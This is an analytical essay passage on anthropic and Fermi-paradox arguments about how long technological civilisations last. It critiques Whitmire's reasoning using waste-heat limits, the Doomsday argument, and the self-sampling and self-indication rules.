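If technological species do usually die young, there might be other signs of it. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, start from the absence of contact. They assume that the galaxy has about a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each stays habitable for 5 billion years, and that every one of them produces a technological civilisation once. The number of civilisations at any given time is then:

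1,000,000 × L/5,000,000,000 = L/5,000

If we are alone in the galaxy, this number is at most 1, and L is at most 5,000 years.

This limit is close to Whitmire's 4,000 years, but the agreement means little because Rahvar and Rouhani consider anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible, which would move the limit to between 50,000 and 500 years. If only one planet in a thousand produced technology, the limit would rise to 5 million years. The absence of contact also does not show that we are alone. Rahvar and Rouhani point out that several civilisations could exist at once without finding each other, and that silence becomes hard to explain only if civilisations last much longer than about 100,000 years. They call their figure an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction.

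Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, offer a physical reason why a technological species might not last. Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. On Earth this heat is now negligible, at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from human greenhouse gases. But if energy use grows by 1% a year, it multiplies by about 20,000 in 1,000 years. Balbi and Lingam calculate that the planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of such growth. They use two thresholds: warming of 6°C, which could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and warming of about 42°C, at which the planet could begin to lose its water. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, a rate that would halve the time.

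Unlike Whitmire, Balbi and Lingam propose a mechanism, waste heat, that would operate on any planet. However, it limits how long energy use can grow rather than how long a species can survive. They say a species could avoid the limit if it stopped increasing its energy use or moved energy-intensive activities into space. A collapse short of extinction would also cut energy use and postpone the problem. Waste heat seems unlikely to cause the permanent ruin that the argument from being first requires, because a species stops producing it when it dies out.

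## Who belongs in the sample, and who gets to ask?

A species can ask how long technological species last as soon as it has the science to do so, which took about a century on Earth. A species that will die out next year and one that will last a billion years would both first ask at roughly our age. If all we know is that a species is asking for the first time, its youth is equally probable whether such species are short-lived or long-lived. The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds don't change.

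Whitmire anticipated this objection in 2017. He replied that it matters only if the typical species survives long enough to ask again, and that by his estimate the chance of surviving beyond 500 years is negligible. But the objection is to that estimate, so he can't use it in reply.

After others raised the objection against the published paper, Whitmire responded in a 2018 letter. He accepts that all young technological species could infer a short lifetime, even if most go on to survive for a very long time. But he replies that the objection narrows the reference class to young technological species, of which we are certain to be typical only by definition. He prefers the class of all technological species, where the assumption that we are typical might be wrong but leads to an interesting result. He adds that the objection does not affect the argument from being first.

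This reply misses part of the objection. A critic can accept the wider class and still deny that we are a random member of it. Balbi and Lingam illustrate the difference in *Beyond Mediocrity*, though they are discussing the origin of life and not Whitmire. An urn contains red and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone draws a single ball and it is white, white balls are probably common. But suppose you were asleep while someone drew ball after ball, and they woke you only when a white one came up. You would see a white ball however rare they were, so seeing one is almost no evidence about the proportions. Likewise, if a species always first asks about its future when it is young, our youth is almost no evidence about how long technological species usually last.

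### Children and infants

Whitmire uses five analogies to show that a member of a narrow class can also be typical of a wider one. For example, someone from an isolated town probably has a height and pulse rate typical of both the town and the whole world. Three of the analogies are about age. If equal numbers of people were alive at every age from 0 to 80, the middle 95% would be aged 2 to 78. A child aged 2 to 16 would then be typical of all people as well as of children. Adolescents would also be typical of all people, as would college students who learn about the principle of mediocrity and immediately apply it to themselves.

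The student is the closest match to our situation, because students also ask the question at a particular stage of life. But the analogy works only because we already know that people go to college about a quarter of the way through their lives. Nobody under two passes the test, and Whitmire concedes that infants are an exception.

Whether we are more like students or infants depends on how long technological species live, which is what he is trying to find out. If they last 500 years, our 100 years are equivalent to the age of 16 in an 80-year life. If they last 4,000 years, we have just turned two. If they last a billion, we are about four minutes old. (These conversions are not his.)

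### Old species can ask again

A better defence of Whitmire is that a species can ask about its future more than once, so if old species were common, a random instance of asking would probably come from an old one. If every species asks once a century, one that lasts 1,000 years asks 10 times and one that lasts a million years asks 10,000 times, but each asks only once at our age of 100 years. If our asking is a random instance, our age is therefore 1,000 times as probable if species last 1,000 years as it is if they last a million. Again, this is not Whitmire's calculation.

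Old species might lose interest in the question or meet enough other species to know the answer, which would make the ratio smaller. The bigger difficulty is that nobody picked us at random from all the times that species ask. Species that ask at the age of 100 exist whether or not others go on to ask 10,000 times. The debate over the Doomsday argument, which Whitmire rejects, also centers on whether we should reason as if we were picked at random.

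### Sampling from the future

The Doomsday argument starts from a person's birth rank, meaning their position in the order of all human births. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, compares two hypotheses, that there will be 200 billion humans in total or that there will be 200 trillion. Suppose you initially give the smaller total a probability of 5%. Your birth rank is about 60 billion, and if you are a random human, you are 1,000 times as likely to have that particular rank if the total is 200 billion. This raises the probability of the smaller total to about 98%. Bostrom thinks that the argument fails, but that most attempts to refute it fail too.

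Whitmire objects that future humans are not available for sampling. He draws an analogy with the Allies' use of serial numbers from captured German tanks in the Second World War. From one serial number, the best guess for how many tanks exist is about twice that number, but the Allies could not have used it to estimate how many tanks Germany would ever build. Likewise, he says, his Dell laptop is not a random pick from all the computers that will ever exist, because it "can only exist now". He therefore compares humans only with species that exist now, of which he assumes there are at least 100 or so.

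Whitmire's laptop example rules out more than he wants. If his laptop could not have been a future laptop, it also could not have been a different laptop that exists today, and humans could not have been one of the other extant species. The Allies had a sample of tanks, but nobody has taken a sample of technological species that happened to include us. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) defends the Doomsday argument and asks its critics why their position in space should be representative of humanity when their position in time is not. Whitmire would need to answer the same question, though Simpson was not writing about him.

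Whitmire's argument from being first may also seem to break his own rule, because the probability of 1/N counts all the species that Earth could produce, and most of those would be in the future. The argument would be consistent with the rule if equal numbers of habitable planets are now at each stage of their habitable periods. Some would be on their first technological species and others on their tenth or their last, so about 1 in N of the species that exist today would be the first on their planet.

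If every habitable planet had formed when Earth did and followed Earth's timetable, all existing technological species would be the first on their planets, whether or not such species ruin their biospheres, so being first would not be evidence of ruin. 1/N is therefore consistent with Whitmire's rule, but it depends on the ages of other planets. This defence does not cover his 2020 comparison of us with species trillions of years in the future.

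### Two sampling rules

Philosophers have proposed two rules for reasoning about one's own place in a population. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, because you would then have been more likely to exist. Whitmire in effect applies the first rule to species instead of individuals, and he does not discuss the second.

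Suppose that b technological species arise each year and that each lasts T years. At any time, bT of them exist. But the number that reach the age of 100 in a given year is b, however large T is, as long as they live that long. The table shows what happens if one species arises every ten years. (The calculations in this subsection are not Whitmire's.)

| | Each species lasts 1,000 years | Each species lasts 1 million years |
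|---|---|---|
| Species that exist at once | 100 | 100,000 |
| Species that turn 100 in a given decade | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a random extant species turns 100 in that decade | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

Under self-sampling, only the last row matters, and our age favours the shorter lifetime by 1,000 to 1. Self-indication also counts the first row, which favours the longer lifetime by 1,000 to 1. If we adopt both rules, the two effects cancel and we can't infer anything from our age about which lifetime is right.

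The same happens to the argument from being first. Suppose a planet has N opportunities, all of which would succeed. If technological species ruin their biospheres, the planet has one such species, and if they don't, it has N. In both cases, exactly one is first. Self-sampling favours ruin by a factor of N, and self-indication favours the alternative by the same factor. These factors cancel, so Whitmire's probabilities of 0.82 and 0.96 return to the 0.5 he started with.

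Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows that this holds in general. If we adopt both rules, the choice of reference class makes no difference, as long as the class includes everyone who could have observed what we have observed. The result depends only on how many such observers each hypothesis predicts.

Neal considers both rules ad hoc and proposes replacing them with one: treat everything we remember as evidence, and ask how probable each hypothesis makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. This usually gives the same results as using both rules. Our memories are those of people in a young species, so he concludes that it is "irrelevant what happens to these species later". He wrote this 11 years before Whitmire's paper, but if he is right, the argument from being early fails.

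Neal does find some reason for pessimism, but it comes from the absence of aliens and not from our age. He writes the probability that someone with your memories exists as:

p × e^(−fpV)

Here p is the probability that such a person arises if no other species interferes. V measures how much opportunity other species have had to reach us, and f is how likely they are to use it, either by colonising Earth before humans evolved or by making themselves known. A high p makes your existence more likely, but it also means that more species could have interfered. None has, which favours a low f.

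The value of f would be low if technological civilisations tended to destroy themselves. In Neal's example, the expected value of a single factor of this kind falls from 0.111 to 0.089, a much smaller change than in the Doomsday argument. But f could also be low simply because interstellar travel is too difficult.

### Universal doomsday

*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) makes a similar argument from being early. They reject the ordinary Doomsday argument on the grounds that the universe contains many civilisations. Long-lived civilisations have more members, so we were more likely to be born into one, and this cancels the evidence from our low birth rank. However, if long-lived civilisations were at all common, nearly everyone would live late in the history of one. Since we don't, they infer that such civilisations are rare everywhere,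 a conclusion they call "universal doomsday".

They conclude that we should worry more about dangers that all civilisations share. For example, the argument makes it more likely that planetary systems in general contain more asteroids than we thought, but it gives us no reason to think that a particular asteroid is on course for Earth.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how strong this argument is. They suppose that a fraction f of civilisations are long-lived and have R times as many members as the rest. The probability that a random observer is as early as we are is then:

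1/(1 + f(R − 1))

If all values of f are equally likely beforehand, the probability that our civilisation will be long-lived falls from 50% to about 1/ln R, which is 7% when R is a million. With the same starting probability, the ordinary Doomsday argument would give about one in a million. But the result depends heavily on the prior. In another of their models, where civilisations face an average of three threats and half survive each one, the probability of long survival is about 4 in a million when R is a billion.

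Their formula also works for Whitmire's example of species that last either 100 years or a billion, although they don't use it this way. R is then the ratio of the lifetimes, 10 million. If every value of f is equally likely beforehand, the probability that most technological species are short-lived rises from 50% to 96%. This is a better argument for his general conclusion than the ones he gives, because it starts from a stated prior and doesn't need a cut-off at 2.5%.

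It gives less support to the 4,000-year limit on the average lifetime. That limit follows from his test for typicality, though he thinks the average could be much higher. The average would be that low only if the billion-year species made up less than about 1 in 260,000 of those that arise, and the probability of this is only 23%.

These results all assume that we reject self-indication. Knobe and colleagues acknowledge that self-indication would cancel every form of the Doomsday argument, including their own. Gerig and colleagues leave it out of their calculations and say they disagree about it among themselves.

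Simpson claims that his version of the argument works under either rule, and it gives a risk of human extinction of about 0.2% a year. He argues that any total number of observers could come from a few large civilisations or many small ones, so a preference for larger totals does not favour large civilisations. In the terms used above, he holds bT fixed, so a longer T means a smaller b. If species last longer, then fewer of them reach the age of 100 each year, and our youth is again evidence for short lifetimes.

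But b depends on planets and evolution, while T depends on what happens after a species develops technology, so there is no obvious reason for longer-lived species to arise less often. If b and T are independent, the two rules still cancel.

### Objections to the rules

The standard objection to self-indication is Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, one theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, another predicts ten, and the ordinary evidence favours neither. A philosopher who accepts self-indication would be a trillion times more confident in the first theory, and would keep believing it despite almost any experiment that seemed to refute it.

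Neal thinks this objection is weaker when the theories agree on the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. Whitmire's hypotheses differ in this way, since a universe of the same size has more technological species at any one time if each species lasts longer.

Lacki (2023) argues in *The Noonday argument* that self-sampling has an equally strange consequence. Suppose you assign a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being. About 109 billion humans have been born, so if they were all conscious, the chance that a random one would be you is 1 in 109 billion. If solipsism is true, the chance is 1. Self-sampling would therefore make you about 99% confident that nobody else is conscious. Neal mainly objects that the answers depend on the choice of reference class, which has nothing to do with the facts in question.

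Lacki concludes that observations of ourselves cannot tell us how other intelligent species are distributed. He cites Whitmire's 2020 paper, but not the 2017 one, as an example of reasoning from such observations. He thinks an outside observer could sometimes learn more. If aliens looked for the nearest technological society, wherever it was, and found that it was young, they would have evidence that such societies are short-lived.

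If they searched one particular place instead, they would be more likely to find a society there the longer societies lasted, and this would cancel the evidence from its youth. Lacki applies this to Proxima b, which orbits the nearest star to the Sun. If we found a very young society there, we might suspect that planets produce many short-lived societies in succession, because otherwise we would have been extremely lucky to find one. That would support Whitmire's conclusion about lifetimes but contradict the one about ruined biospheres.

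### Choosing the class

Simpson thinks the variety of possible reference classes is harmless. He was born at about 56°N, and he could use the number of people born further south to estimate how many were born further north, whether he counted people in Scotland, Europe or the whole world. Each estimate would be reasonable for its own class. He thinks the mistake is to choose a landmark because it is close to you, such as by counting only people born since the invention of nuclear weapons, which would make the end of humanity seem imminent.

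By this standard, Whitmire's class is suspect, even though Simpson strongly supports reasoning from typicality. Electronic devices are also a recent landmark, and a species can't define itself by a landmark it hasn't reached. Whitmire could reply that he chose his definition because a species that can change its environment can also ruin it. That is a good reason to be interested in such species, but it doesn't make us a random sample of them.

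In other work, Simpson argued that most intelligent aliens live in smaller populations than ours and have larger bodies, with a typical mass of 314 kilograms, because a random observer is more likely to belong to a large population of small individuals. Ruhmkorff and Jiang (2019), in *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, accept the direction of this inference but reject the number, which depends on an arbitrary choice of how widely body sizes vary. Whitmire's limits of 500 and 4,000 years have a similar weakness, since they depend on the distribution of ages he chooses.

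Ruhmkorff and Jiang also point out that some advanced civilisations may include non-biological observers. Whitmire excludes these from his class because they could make us atypical. But he is supposed to test what follows if we are typical of the class, and here he uses our typicality to decide what belongs in it.

The word "biological" also changes what his conclusions mean. Suppose every technological species builds intelligent machines within 500 years and the machines then replace it. All technological species would be short-lived by his definition, but they would not have ruined their planets. If the machines stayed and kept new species from evolving, every technological species would also be the first on its planet.

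Whitmire rules out this kind of blocking because we are still young. But our youth is evidence only about the lifetimes of biological species, and the machines could last much longer. If he included machines in the class, most of its members would be old machines and we would be highly atypical, so self-sampling would count against this scenario.
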